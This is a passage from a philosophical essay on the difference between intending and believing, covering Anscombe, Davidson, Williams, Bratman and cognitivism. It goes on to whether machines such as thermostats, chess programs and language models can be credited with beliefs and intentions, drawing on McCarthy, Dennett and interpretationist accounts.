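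Miller, in *Intentions and Consequences*, also divides verbs of action by whether they entail an intention. Miller argues that every plain sentence of the form "A did X" at least implies, without strictly entailing, that A did X intentionally. "Tom broke the window" would then be true but misleading if Tom had slipped on the ice and put his elbow through the glass. The claim seems too broad, because "Tom sneezed" doesn't suggest that Tom sneezed intentionally, but it is plausible for many verbs.

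A speaker can cancel this weaker suggestion. Someone who says "The program opened the door" can add, without contradiction, that the program intended nothing. The same addition would contradict "The program greeted the visitor." If the program displayed "Good morning" without any intention, the speaker has to take back "greeted" and say what appeared on the screen.

When a verb entails an intention, the intention must exist, but nobody has to prove it separately. Anscombe observed that a marriage does not normally require special proof that the couple meant to marry. Invalidating the marriage does require special proof that the intention was missing, for instance because one of them did not understand the ceremony.

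### Four verbs in a grid

A verb may require an intention whether or not it is intensional. All four combinations occur:

| | Requires an intention | Requires no intention |
|---|---|---|
| Intensional | Seek: one can seek a relative but no particular one, and to seek is to try to find | Believe: one can believe that Jones is harmless but not that the Mad Strangler is, and most beliefs form without anyone meaning them to |
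| Extensional object | Greet: whoever greets Jones greets the Mad Strangler, but nobody greets anyone without meaning to greet someone | Weigh down: snow on the oldest branch of a tree weighs down that branch under any name, and snow intends nothing |

Oedipus could seek a member of his family without seeking any particular one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he could not embrace a member of his family without embracing a particular one, and the same is true of "greet". Quine's paraphrase of "look for" as "endeavour to find" suggests why "seek" is in the top left of the grid. Endeavouring requires an intention, and one can endeavour to find something that does not exist.

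"Seek" is the easiest of the four entries to dispute, since people say that roots seek water and missiles seek heat. One could treat these sentences as Chisholm treated the cash register that "knows" arithmetic, and say instead that roots grow towards moisture. Anyone who insists that roots literally seek water is using "seek" in a sense that requires no intention, and the entry is then right only for the sense in which a person seeks a lost key.

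### One wedding, two descriptions

"Marry" belongs in the same part of the grid as "greet". Oedipus married Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, so he married his mother. But the substitution fails if we add "intentionally", because Oedipus intentionally married Jocasta but did not intentionally marry his mother. The adverb creates an opacity that "marry" does not have on its own, so here the logic of reports is connected to the idea of acting on purpose.

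Donald Davidson, like Anscombe, held that an action is a single event that people can describe in many ways, and that it is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. For Davidson, a person is the agent of an event if what they do is intentional under at least one description. Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta, and marrying her was the same event as marrying his mother, so he did marry his mother, although he never meant to.

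The same event can also fit verbs that require an intention and verbs that do not. In a later example of Anscombe's, which Millgram quotes, a person puts ink on paper, signs her name, joins a petition to the governor and keeps a promise, all in one action. "Signing" requires an intention, but "putting ink on paper" does not, since a leaking pen can do it. Both can describe the same hand movement, so the requirement comes with the description, and Anscombe's lists sort descriptions rather than events.

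Oedipus's mother is still someone he intentionally married, just as Ortcutt, on Quine's repaired account, is someone Ralph believes to be a spy. This wording identifies the woman Oedipus meant to marry but doesn't specify how he thought of her.

### Intentions with equivalent contents

Ignorance is not the only reason someone may do a thing intentionally under one description and not another. Oedipus did not know who Jocasta was, but the man pumping for his wages knows that the water is poisoned. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) go further in *Hyperintensional Intention*, arguing that a person can intend one thing without intending another even when the person knows that the two are necessarily equivalent.

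Logicians often represent the content of an attitude by the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, in which it is true. Clauses that are true in exactly the same worlds then have the same content. An attitude is hyperintensional if replacing one such clause with the other can still change whether a report of the attitude is true. If *I*φ means "the agent intends that φ", two principles are at issue:

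- Closure under entailment: if φ entails ψ, then *I*φ implies *I*ψ.
- Closure under equivalence: if φ and ψ are necessarily equivalent, then *I*φ is true if and only if *I*ψ is.

If intention were closed under entailment, people would intend too much. Philosophers have long discussed a similar case in which someone goes to the dentist for a filling and knows that it will hurt, but does not intend to be in pain. This is not a counterexample to closure under equivalence, because a person can be in pain without having a filling.

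Khaitovich and Özgün offer two counterexamples to closure under equivalence. In one, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment halves the risk. By agreeing to treatment, he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance, but he does not intend to lose them with a 50% chance. In the other, a citizen intends to pay her taxes in a country whose monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. She knows that "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" are equivalent there, but she need not intend the spending. Since neither person is ignorant of the equivalence, Khaitovich and Özgün explain the cases by control. They hold that people intend only what they believe they control, and the citizen controls whether she pays but not how the monarch spends the money.

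An earlier theory by Beddor and Goldstein ties intentions to a decision problem, which divides the possible worlds into the options an agent is considering. Someone going to the station might consider taking the bus, taking the tram or walking. On the version closest to their own that Khaitovich and Özgün discuss, she intends that φ if two conditions hold:

1. φ is true in every world in which her intentions are satisfied.
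2. The distinctions φ draws between worlds are among those her decision problem already draws.

She can therefore intend to take the bus or the tram without having chosen between them. If the bus and tram both pass a bakery, she need not intend to pass it, because her three options may not settle whether she does. But two simple sentences that are true in the same worlds divide the worlds in the same way, so an agent who intends one must intend the other. Khaitovich and Özgün avoid this by also considering what sentences are about, which can differ even when the sentences are true in the same worlds. In their logic, rational intentions are still consistent, and anyone who intends two things still intends both together.

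The counterexamples are imperfect. The citizen's two sentences are equivalent only in worlds where the monarch keeps to custom. On Khaitovich and Özgün's own explanation, the patient controls the reduction in risk, which is not the same as either 50% claim. In a cleaner case, a carpenter cuts a flat triangle with three equal sides because each side has to match a rail. She knows that a flat triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles. If asked why she made the angles equal, she may say that she didn't care about the angles and only needed the sides to match. The man pumping for his wages gave the same kind of answer about the poison.

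The carpenter is also a problem for the explanation by control. Khaitovich and Özgün want closure to hold when an agent controls both outcomes and knows all the relevant facts, and the carpenter seems to control the angles as fully as the sides. They could reply by using an account they cite, on which an agent controls an outcome only if her actions are central to explaining why it comes about. Perhaps geometry, and not the carpenter, explains why the angles are equal. But the angles are equal because she cut the sides equal, and she could have made them unequal by cutting the sides differently. Her reason for cutting the triangle that way distinguishes intending equal sides from intending equal angles more clearly than her control does.

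## Why believing is not a kind of intending

The carpenter believes that her triangle will have three equal angles, but she does not intend it to. Her case suggests that expecting a result of one's own action differs from intending it, but does not explain how. Some philosophers think that an intention just is a belief about what one is going to do. If they are right, showing that a program has beliefs may go some way towards showing that it has intentions.

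### The shopping list

Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" and the basket contains margarine. The detective should correct his list, but the shopper should go back for butter. It would be silly for the shopper to change his list to "margarine" instead. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains.

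A belief is like the detective's list. If a guard believes the door is open when it is shut, he should change his mind. An intention is like the shopper's list. If the guard intends to open the door but opens the window by mistake, he should then open the door. Clark makes a related point about truth in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*. If you think you will sleep in the parlour but end up in the attic, your belief was false. If you intended to sleep in the parlour, you have failed to do what you intended, but it would be odd to call your intention false.

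The metaphor of fit does not fully distinguish intentions from other attitudes. It puts desires and hopes on the same side as intentions, since nobody has to stop wanting butter because there is none in the basket. People also revise intentions to suit the facts, and a shopper may sensibly cross butter off the list if the shop has run out. Anscombe's own terms were "mistake in judgement" and "mistake in performance", and Frost (2012) bases an account of intentional action on them. These terms separate intentions from desires as well as from beliefs. A man who reaches for the butter and picks up margarine has made a mistake in performance, but a man who wants a cigarette and does not smoke one has made no such mistake.

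### Believing at will

You can raise your arm because someone offers you ten pounds to do it, but you can't believe that it is raining for that reason when you can see that it is dry. In "Deciding to Believe", an essay in *Problems of the Self*, Williams argued that this is no accident of human psychology. He compared believing with blushing, which people can't do at will but could perhaps learn to control, as they can hold their breath. He thought that nobody could ever learn to believe at will, because beliefs aim at truth.

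By this he meant, among other things, that beliefs are true or false, and that to believe something is to believe that it is true. Someone who could acquire a belief at will could acquire it whether or not it was true, and would know this. But then she could hardly regard the result as a belief of hers, a state that is supposed to represent how things are. Harvard University's *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a class handout, reconstructs part of the argument in roughly these steps:

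1. If I can believe at will, I must be able to know that I can.
2. To know that, I must be able to know, of some belief I still hold, that I acquired it at will.
3. If I acquired a belief at will, I acquired it regardless of whether it was true.
4. I cannot know that I acquired a belief in this way and still hold it on the same basis.
5. So I cannot believe at will.

The second step is doubtful. People know that they can forget things, yet nobody can know of a particular fact that she has forgotten it while it is still forgotten. One might answer that forgetting is not an action, and that we know what we can do by knowing what we are doing when we do it.

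Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, attacks the same step with a story about a community called Credam. Its members occasionally think it would be good to believe something they do not believe, and will themselves to believe it. They can do this only with claims for which they already had some evidence, and they immediately forget having done it. If a friend tells a Credamite that he willed himself into a belief, he may not believe the friend. If he does, he usually loses the belief and remembers having willed it. So each Credamite knows that he has this ability, but never knows that he used it to acquire a belief he still holds. Bennett does not think Credam is really possible, but he thinks Williams's argument fails to rule it out.

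Bennett also objects that the argument would rule out acquiring a belief through hypnosis, which Williams accepts someone could arrange to do. In Williams's example, a man whose son has almost certainly drowned might go to a hypnotist because he is too miserable without the belief that his son is alive. Williams thinks this is deeply irrational but not incoherent. Yet if nobody can knowingly hold a belief that he acquired regardless of its truth, the hypnotised father faces the same difficulty as someone who believes at will. The argument therefore doesn't explain why believing at will is impossible when acquiring a belief through hypnosis is not.

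Williams's second reason is that beliefs about the world must depend regularly on what we perceive, and a state we could produce at will would not. Bennett replies that this must be true of most such beliefs but need not be true of all. He looked for his own explanation and admitted he had not found one. He also noticed that desires seem just as involuntary. You can get someone to want to raise his arm by paying him to raise it, but not by paying him to want to. Since desires do not aim at truth, this casts some doubt on whether truth alone can explain why belief is involuntary.

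Hieronymi (2009) argues in *Believing at Will* that Williams and Bennett confuse doing something voluntarily with doing it directly. Her father could wiggle his ears without using his hands. She has to use her hands, but she still wiggles her ears voluntarily. A god who could make soup just by deciding to would find it easier than we do, but his soup-making would be no more voluntary than ours. On her account, the Credamites' voluntary action is making themselves believe, and the belief is the product of that action, as soup is the product of cooking.

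She tests this by supposing that a Credamite's power fails when he decides to believe that his children are safe. We can ask him why he thought the belief worth having, but we cannot ask him why he thinks they are safe, because he doesn't yet think so. If he had decided to make soup and the stove had failed, we could still ask him whether soup was worth the trouble, because deciding on an action commits him to every part of it. Deciding to believe did not commit him to his children's being safe, so believing was not part of the action he decided on.

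Hieronymi explains the difference by the question a person settles in each case. To believe that the butler did it is to settle whether he did it, and the believer has to answer for that with reasons that bear on the butler's guilt. To intend to run for office is to settle whether to run. Someone who would find a belief comforting has a reason to try to acquire it, but that does not settle whether it is true. Hieronymi says that believing for such a reason makes no more sense than subtracting two by adding one.

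### A million for an intention

A puzzle that the American philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983 shows that intentions, like beliefs, are not always up to us. In it, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account by morning, and you are free to change your mind and not drink.

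Drinking the toxin would be easy, and most people would put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could be settled on drinking. So it seems that you can't form an intention, or a belief, just because someone will pay you to have it. Some people reply that a resolute person could form the intention and stick to it. But even a resolute person must be persuaded that drinking makes sense as part of a policy of sticking to resolutions, and can't rely on the prize for the intention alone.

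The contrast between raising an arm and believing that it is raining was therefore unfair, because it compared an action with a state of mind. Hieronymi's account allows a better comparison, between intending and believing. The billionaire's money bears on whether it would be good to intend to drink, but not on whether to drink. Similarly, a prize for believing that it is raining has no bearing on whether it is raining.

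Even when we compare like with like, believing and intending differ in the reasons that support them. If it would be good for the door to be open, that is a reason to open it, and it can lead someone to intend to do so, but it is no reason to believe that the door is open. A person can also settle on one of two equally good routes home, but she can't reasonably settle on believing that the door is open when the evidence that it is shut is equally strong. According to the Harvard handout, some voluntarists hold that people can choose what to believe in such cases. But choosing would not give someone a better answer to "Why do you think it's open?", whereas "I had to go one way or the other" is a good explanation for taking the left-hand road.

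### The two bombers

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), compares two bomber pilots on the same side. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in it, because he expects their deaths to frighten the enemy into surrender. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory, knowing that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next to it. He has worried about this and decided that destroying the factory outweighs their deaths.

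Both pilots are sure that they will kill the children, but only Terror Bomber intends to. Bratman shows this by considering what else each would think and do. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, which might include finding out when they are at school, while Strategic Bomber does not. Suppose each thinks of ordering a troop movement that would help the war effort but also lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to reject the idea because it would ruin his plan, but Strategic Bomber has no such reason to reject it. If the children moved to another building while the planes were in the air, Terror Bomber would change course to follow them.

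This doesn't excuse Strategic Bomber or settle what he does "intentionally", and someone might blame the two pilots equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds, unlike Anscombe, that the man pumping for his wages poisons the household intentionally, but it agrees with her that he has no intention to poison anyone. The lack of intention is what matters for the comparison with belief. A person can be certain that he will bring something about, and even weigh it when deciding what to do, without intending it.

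### What plans demand

Bratman thinks that intentions matter because people make plans. They can't work everything out at the moment of action, and they have to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. A woman who intends to be in Leeds by noon can put off deciding how to get there, but she has to decide eventually. If she also intends to be in London at noon, she has to give up one of those intentions, though she can reasonably want to be in both places. She also shouldn't keep reconsidering her plan, because it would then be of little use to her or to the people waiting for her in Leeds.

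Now suppose she merely believes she will be in Leeds by noon, because she fell asleep on the wrong train and woke to find that it doesn't stop before Leeds. Her belief does not require her to find a means of getting there, and if the train broke down, she would have no reason to look for a bus to Leeds.

Some of these demands also apply to beliefs. It is irrational to believe that one will be in Leeds at noon and that one will be in London at noon, just as it is irrational to intend both. The demand to find means separates the two states most clearly. But even this demand might come from belief, if intending to do something includes believing that one will do it.

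### The case that intending is believing

Cognitivism about intention is the view that intending to do something is, or at least involves, believing that one will do it. In 1976, Gilbert Harman defended the weaker claim that intending involves such a belief. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya went further and identified an intention with a special kind of belief about one's own action, one that helps bring the action about. There are good reasons for cognitivism, though it may seem perverse after the Strategic Bomber example.

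One reason is that people seem to know what they intend to do. Clark quotes Setiya's example that if he has no idea his humming of Beethoven's Ninth is driving his wife crazy, he is not doing so intentionally. Clark adds a case about the future. You are about to open a door, and someone asks why you are going to let the cat out. If you didn't know there was a cat, you were going to let it out, but you did not intend to.

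The way people express their intentions also supports cognitivism. Williams himself observed that the direct way to express an intention is to state plainly "I will do it", not "I intend to do it", just as the direct way to express the belief that it is raining is to state "It is raining". The same words can even express either state. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler borrow Anscombe's sentence "I am going to fail this exam". A student may say this because she has not studied, or because she has decided to fail, perhaps to impress someone. They hold that she expresses a belief in both cases, and that this belief is a prediction if she holds it because of evidence and an intention if she holds it because she sees failing as worthwhile.

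They answer the argument from direction of fit with Velleman's distinction between two ways of accepting that something is true. A person can accept it to reflect the truth, as the detective does, or to create the truth, as the shopper does. Both are beliefs, because both commit the person to things being a certain way, but only the detective's has to rest on evidence. This does not allow people to believe whatever would be pleasant to believe. The student's reasons have to show that failing would be worthwhile, not just that believing she will fail would be.

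This also explains how people respond to difficulty. When the evidence suggests that you may not finish a marathon, you should become less confident if you were only predicting that you would, but you can train harder if you intend to finish.

Planning provides another argument. Schwenkler points out that someone who intends to go to a conference books a hotel room there and keeps those days free, which makes sense only if he believes he will be there. Cognitivists can try to explain in the same way why someone who intends an end must find the means to it. If the woman intends to be in Leeds, then she believes she will be there. If she also believes she will be there only if she buys a ticket, she should believe she will buy one. In *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, Ratoff (2023) asks whether all practical reason might be a kind of theoretical reason.

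### Doubts about the belief requirement

Bratman replies that people can intend things they are not sure they will do. He might intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that, once on his bicycle, he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and ride straight past. If he thought about it, he would believe neither that he will stop nor that he won't. Davidson made much the same point with the man who tries to make ten carbon copies at once. Such cases also weaken the argument from planning. It can make sense to book a refundable room because one intends to go and will probably manage it.

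Clark responds to the bookshop case by saying that the cyclist has two answers to the question of whether he will stop. He doesn't know if he goes by the evidence, but as a matter of decision he says that he will. Clark calls the second answer "directive" and counts it as a belief, because if the cyclist rides past, he will have been wrong about whether he would stop. Without such an answer, the cyclist would still be making up his mind and would not intend to stop.

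This saves the claim that intending entails believing, but only by broadening what counts as belief. On Clark's definition, even a hunch that a coin will land heads makes one wrong if it lands tails, and people can hold a directive belief while agnostic on the evidence. Someone who sides with Bratman can grant that the cyclist has settled the matter in his own mind and say that this is what intending is. The two sides then agree about almost everything the cyclist will think, say and do, and much of their disagreement is about what to call his state of mind.

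Clark thinks intentions entail beliefs but are not beliefs. He compares an intention to a planet, which has to orbit a star but isn't a star or partly made of one. He also argues that a belief about what one will do is not enough for an intention. In an example he takes from Sarah Paul, Anna decides to end her love affair and tells herself she will, but her passion is so strong, and her marriage so miserable, that she was never going to try. Clark thinks she believes she will end it but does not intend to.

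Anna's case is also a problem for the attempt to explain the demand to find means. Bratman has argued that people can be mistaken about their own intentions. Suppose the woman going to Leeds wrongly believes that she intends to buy a ticket, and believes that she will buy one. Her beliefs fit together, but she has not settled on a means to her end, which is the failure the demand was supposed to rule out. A cognitivist could insist that her belief about the ticket must also be practical. That reply works only if we can already tell practical beliefs from other beliefs about what we will do, and the most natural way to do that is to ask whether they require us to find means.

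### One direction only

Even if the strongest cognitivists are right that every intention is a belief, it does not follow that every belief is an intention. Most beliefs are not about what the believer will do. To take an example from Williams, nobody who believes that Greek speakers once lived in ancient Crete intends anything by believing it.

Even a belief about one's own future actions is usually not an intention. Marušić and Schwenkler count such a belief as an intention only when a person holds it because she sees the action as worthwhile. This excludes the student who expects to fail because she has not studied. It also excludes Strategic Bomber, who believes he will kill the children but does not see killing them as an end or as a means to one. Clark describes someone who knows he can't bottle up his anger at his boss indefinitely and concludes that he will scold him sooner or later.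 He wants to scold his boss, and he bases his belief that he will on that desire, but he does not intend to do it. According to Clark, cognitivists have rarely if ever claimed that believing you will do something entails intending to do it.

If a program believes that the door is open, cognitivism gives us no reason to think that it intends to do anything. But if we had good reason to think that a program intended to open the door, a cognitivist would conclude that it also believed that it would open the door.

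### A machine that cannot lie

Believing could be distinct from intending and still require the ability to intend. That leaves open whether a being that cannot intend could believe anything. Williams considers this question in "Deciding to Believe" using an imaginary machine.

The machine collects information through sensors and stores it. It reaches some of its internal states from others by something like inference. It prints sentences and can mark the ones it asserts, as opposed to those it only supposes for the sake of argument. What it prints is true or false, and so, indirectly, are the states that produce it. But those states lead directly to what it prints. If the machine is in the state that normally leads it to print "The flight leaves at six" and it prints "The flight leaves at seven", it has broken down. It can't be trying to mislead anyone, because its builders have given it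 no way to do that.

Williams concludes that the machine has no beliefs, only something poorer that he calls "B-states". He says full belief requires the possibility of deliberately keeping quiet and of saying something other than what one believes, "so in a sense we need the will". He argues that a belief is what makes an assertion sincere or insincere, and the machine's printouts can be neither. He does not mean that people choose their beliefs, and he allows that some other machine might have beliefs.

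More surprisingly, Williams says that his machine can know things, such as when the aircraft leaves. Philosophers have often treated knowledge as belief with something added. Williams thinks they were misled by imagining an examiner who already has the answer and checks whether a candidate has good reasons for it. Usually we want to find someone who can tell us what we do not know, and for that purpose a reliable source is enough. When a woman tells her lover that her husband knows about their affair, she means that he has found out, and it would be absurd for the lover to object that the husband only picked it up from gossip.

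The argument is weakest where it moves from having no choice about what to say to having no beliefs. A child who is too young to lie may point to the cupboard where she thinks the biscuits are, and it seems natural to say that she believes they are there. Williams could call this belief impoverished, as he does the beliefs of animals, but his reason in their case was different. When a fox mask frightens a rabbit, we can't tell whether the rabbit took it for a fox or just for a predator, because we have no independent way to find out which concepts the rabbit has. The machine prints words, so this difficulty is at least less severe in its case. Williams's argument therefore rests almost entirely on the machine's inability to be insincere, and the example of the child suggests that this isn't enough to show that the machine has no beliefs.

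As a first approximation, Bennett says that a creature believes something if it is disposed to behave in ways that would satisfy its desires if that thing were true. A creature that contains information believes it only if the information affects how the creature pursues its ends. On this view, a program that only kept a log of doors would have no beliefs about them, however accurate the log was. Bennett's account therefore supports requiring desires and behaviour that serves them, which a creature could have without ever being settled on a plan.

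Davidson made the most demanding proposal, in *Thought and Talk* (1975), and *Rational Animals* (1982). He argued that only a creature that can interpret the speech of others has beliefs. His argument has three steps:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of a belief.
2. To have that concept, it must grasp the difference between what someone takes to be so and what is so.
3. It can grasp that difference only by communicating with others in a language.

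Davidson supported the first step with an example about surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, and you empty the pocket and find none. Davidson thought that to be surprised, you must notice that what you believed was false, which requires a belief about a belief. He connected belief to intention through language. On his account, people speak intending their hearers to interpret their words in a certain way, and a hearer can work out what the words mean only by making assumptions about what the speaker believes and wants. A being that could not intend anything could not speak in this sense, and so, if Davidson is right, it could not believe anything either.

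Davidson admitted in 1982 that he did not know how to prove that only communication could provide the contrast between belief and truth. The first step is also open to doubt. A dog that runs to its bowl and finds it empty may stop, sniff around and look elsewhere. We can explain this by saying that it expected food, without supposing that it had thoughts about its expectation. Davidson could reply that the dog is not really surprised, but he would then have to say the same of a baby who cannot yet talk.

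## The case for ascribing beliefs and intentions wherever they predict behaviour

Williams and Davidson both asked what else a creature must be able to do before it can have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the American computer scientist John McCarthy said he would not try to answer people who hold that a machine has no mental qualities unless it can do some further thing. He thought the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds", so he wanted to consider belief, knowledge, intention and free will one at a time.

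McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair it. An ascription can be legitimate but hardly useful. He doubted that we are ever logically required to ascribe beliefs, even to people.

Ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even to an engineer who has its complete listing. She could work out the program's behaviour by simulating it, but the simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and she usually can't see what state the program is in at a given moment. McCarthy's example was a system that shares one computer among many users and won't run a certain man's program. A technician might guess that the system believes he has used up his quota, or that he has only just had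 a turn, and can often test these guesses while knowing surprisingly little about the code.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

McCarthy also described a thermostat that turns the heat on when a room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. He granted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy.

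This way of talking was more useful when his own house became too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. A plumber needs to distinguish between believing something false and trying without success, because this separates a bad sensor from a bad valve.

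McCarthy proposed criteria for judging a whole assignment of beliefs to a machine's states, rather than letting people ascribe beliefs one by one as they liked. The criteria partly answer an objection many people will raise, that a view which ascribes beliefs to thermostats is too permissive to tell us anything about minds. The beliefs should be mostly consistent, include the obvious consequences of one another, and change sensibly as new observations and messages come in. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. It should believe any assertions it makes, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. We should ascribe only as many beliefs as we need to account for what the machine does, so we ascribe none to a stone. The machine believes something if every reasonably good assignment includes that belief.

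More than one assignment of beliefs might pass. McCarthy compared the problem to breaking a code, where nobody can prove that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. The thermostat is like a very short message. McCarthy gave a second assignment for it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and said it was not clear which assignment was better. The same device connected to a fish tank would do the same things, but we would say its beliefs were about water. Under McCarthy's rule, the thermostat believes only what all the good assignments have in common, which may be almost nothing.

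Dennett later put a similar limit on the example. As Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?*, Dennett accepted that a thermostat could count as a simple believer but denied that it has beliefs about rooms or boilers, because it can't tell them from other things. On this view, it believes only that "the something is too something". The view therefore ascribes less to a thermostat than it seems to, but still too much for people who think a thermostat has no beliefs, and McCarthy's criteria give them no reason to change their minds.

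### "What are your intentions?"

In his notes *Remarks on intentions* (1979), McCarthy proposed starting with the simplest circumstances in which the word "intention" is useful. In his example, the pilot of a small plane near San Francisco calls an air traffic controller, who asks what his intentions are. The pilot asks to cross the controlled airspace on his way to Palo Alto. The controller either gives him a height and a heading or tells him to stay out.

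The controller wants to help the plane reach its destination without endangering other planes, and isn't interested in what it is like for the pilot to carry out an intention. McCarthy wrote that if the pilot or the controller or both were computer programs, the considerations that govern the use of the word "would not be much different".

The controller learns more from the pilot's answer than from a bare prediction. If he refuses entry to the airspace, the pilot will fly around it and still head for Palo Alto. Bratman's account leads us to expect this, since someone who intends to get somewhere has to find another means when one fails. A program that found another route when refused the first would give the controller the same reason to speak of its intentions. The woman who fell asleep on the train to Leeds could also have said where she would be at noon, but nobody could have relied on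 her to get there if the train broke down.

McCarthy's account of intention works less well. In the longer paper, he was tempted to say that a machine intends to do something when it believes that it will do it and that it could do otherwise. He decided against this as a definition but kept it as an axiom, so anything that meets the condition has the intention. Strategic Bomber meets it, because he believes that he will kill the children in the school and that he could turn back, but he does not intend to kill them. McCarthy also mentioned that the philosopher David Armstrong wanted to add a commitment to doing the thing one way or another. That fits the pilot and rules out Strategic Bomber, who would do nothing to make sure that the children died.

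### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Eight years before McCarthy's paper, Dennett had asked how someone might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer, and distinguished three strategies, or stances:

- From the physical stance, one traces the effects of electrical signals through the machine using the laws of nature.
- From the design stance, one follows the instructions in the program and assumes that the machine works as its designers meant it to.
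- From the Intentional stance, one assumes that the machine has certain information and certain goals, and works out the most rational move.

The same person can switch between the stances. The physical stance suits someone repairing the computer, and the design stance suits someone redesigning it. An opponent needs the Intentional stance, because by 1971 the best chess computers were so complex that even their designers could not predict their moves from the program. Dennett remarked that anyone may refuse to take this stance, but will then lose to the computer.

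Dennett defined an Intentional system as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has them. He therefore thought it misplaced to doubt whether a chess computer really believes that your queen is in danger. We can call what we ascribe to it "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and still predict the same moves.

Saying only that the computer has information isn't enough, because it must have that information in a form it can use to choose moves. A man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he can't read has information in a sense, but it wouldn't help him in a quiz. Dennett argued that describing how the computer has usable information takes us back to something very like belief.

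The capital I in "Intentional" recalls the footnote in which Dennett tests idioms by substitution. An idiom can also pass his test if quantifiers can't capture its objects in the usual way, as when someone wants a sloop but no particular sloop. He called the test "apparently slapdash" and relied on people agreeing about particular cases. Predictions of chess moves would naturally use such idioms. If your grandfather carved your bishop, it helps to know that the computer wants to capture your bishop, but it would be odd to say that it wants to capture your grandfather's carving. However, this tests the words we use to make the prediction, and nobody concluded that the clinic's database had done anything on purpose when it passed a similar test.

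McCarthy agreed with Dennett's reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines but thought Dennett had ascribed too many to chess programs. The programs' beliefs almost always concerned particular positions. No program of the time could represent the general claim that a player can cramp an opponent by putting pressure on a weak pawn, and McCarthy thought this explained many of the programs' weaknesses. So people who accept Dennett's reasons can still disagree about what a particular chess program believes, and can settle the disagreement by looking at how it plays.

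### From useful to true

In 1971 Dennett avoided saying that the chess computer really had beliefs, but by 1987 he held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Frankish). The later claim is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well enough.

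Goldstein and Lederman (2025) defend a recent version of this view. Suppose we predict what a system will do by assuming that it is rational and has certain beliefs and desires. On their version, the system has those beliefs and desires if such predictions are good enough, and lacks them otherwise. Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote this version in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, where they measure how well a single inferred degree of belief predicts a language model's answers. They set aside whether Goldstein and Lederman's account of belief is right.

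In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (whether it makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently) and its tractability (whether the predictions are easy to derive). Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is tractable but has no power, since we can't tell when the apple wants to fall except by watching it fall. If we say that a friend wants coffee, however, we can predict that she will buy a cup, that she won't want more after drinking a lot of it, and that she may want some again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but we couldn't use it in practice to predict any of this.

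*AI and World Models* (2026) objects that the intentional stance is an instinct that misleads people into crediting language models with beliefs, desires and even consciousness. This is a fair warning to users, but interpretationists don't say that a machine has beliefs whenever people feel that it does. Lederman and Mahowald discuss ELIZA, an early chatbot that worked from stock replies. Even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, treating it as a lookup table would better predict its behaviour, including its mistakes, so interpretationists would say the person was wrong to think it had beliefs.

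A harder objection to answer is that a prediction can succeed even when the state it mentions doesn't exist. Children at a puppet show predict quite well what the puppet will do by supposing that it thinks the crocodile has gone home, though the puppet thinks nothing. An interpretationist can reply that the children's predictions hold only while someone is working the puppet, and that the beliefs that explain the show belong to the puppeteer. That seems right, but it means we have to look at what produces the behaviour to find out whose beliefs explain it. A language model has no puppeteer choosing its words, though it can write in the voice of a character who believes things that the model denies in other conversations. Smolin and Wilder mention proposals that the believer is the underlying model, a single running instance of it, or the model while it is playing a certain persona.

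In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and dispositions to act. They draw on research into the models' inner workings to argue that the models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation. Their approach requires more than successful prediction, so a puppet would fail because it has no internal representations.

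Making tractability a condition of having beliefs also creates a problem. Suppose someone invented an easy-to-use tool that predicted a language model's output better than talk of its beliefs does. The model would then seem to lose its beliefs although nothing in it had changed. Lederman and Mahowald expect no such tool, and compare research on the insides of models to neuroscience, which hasn't stopped anyone from explaining people by what they believe, but this only makes the case unlikely. Dennett, who describes his own view as mild realism, has a better answer. He holds that beliefs are real patterns in the behaviour, whether or not anyone needs them to make a prediction.

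### Marion Starlight

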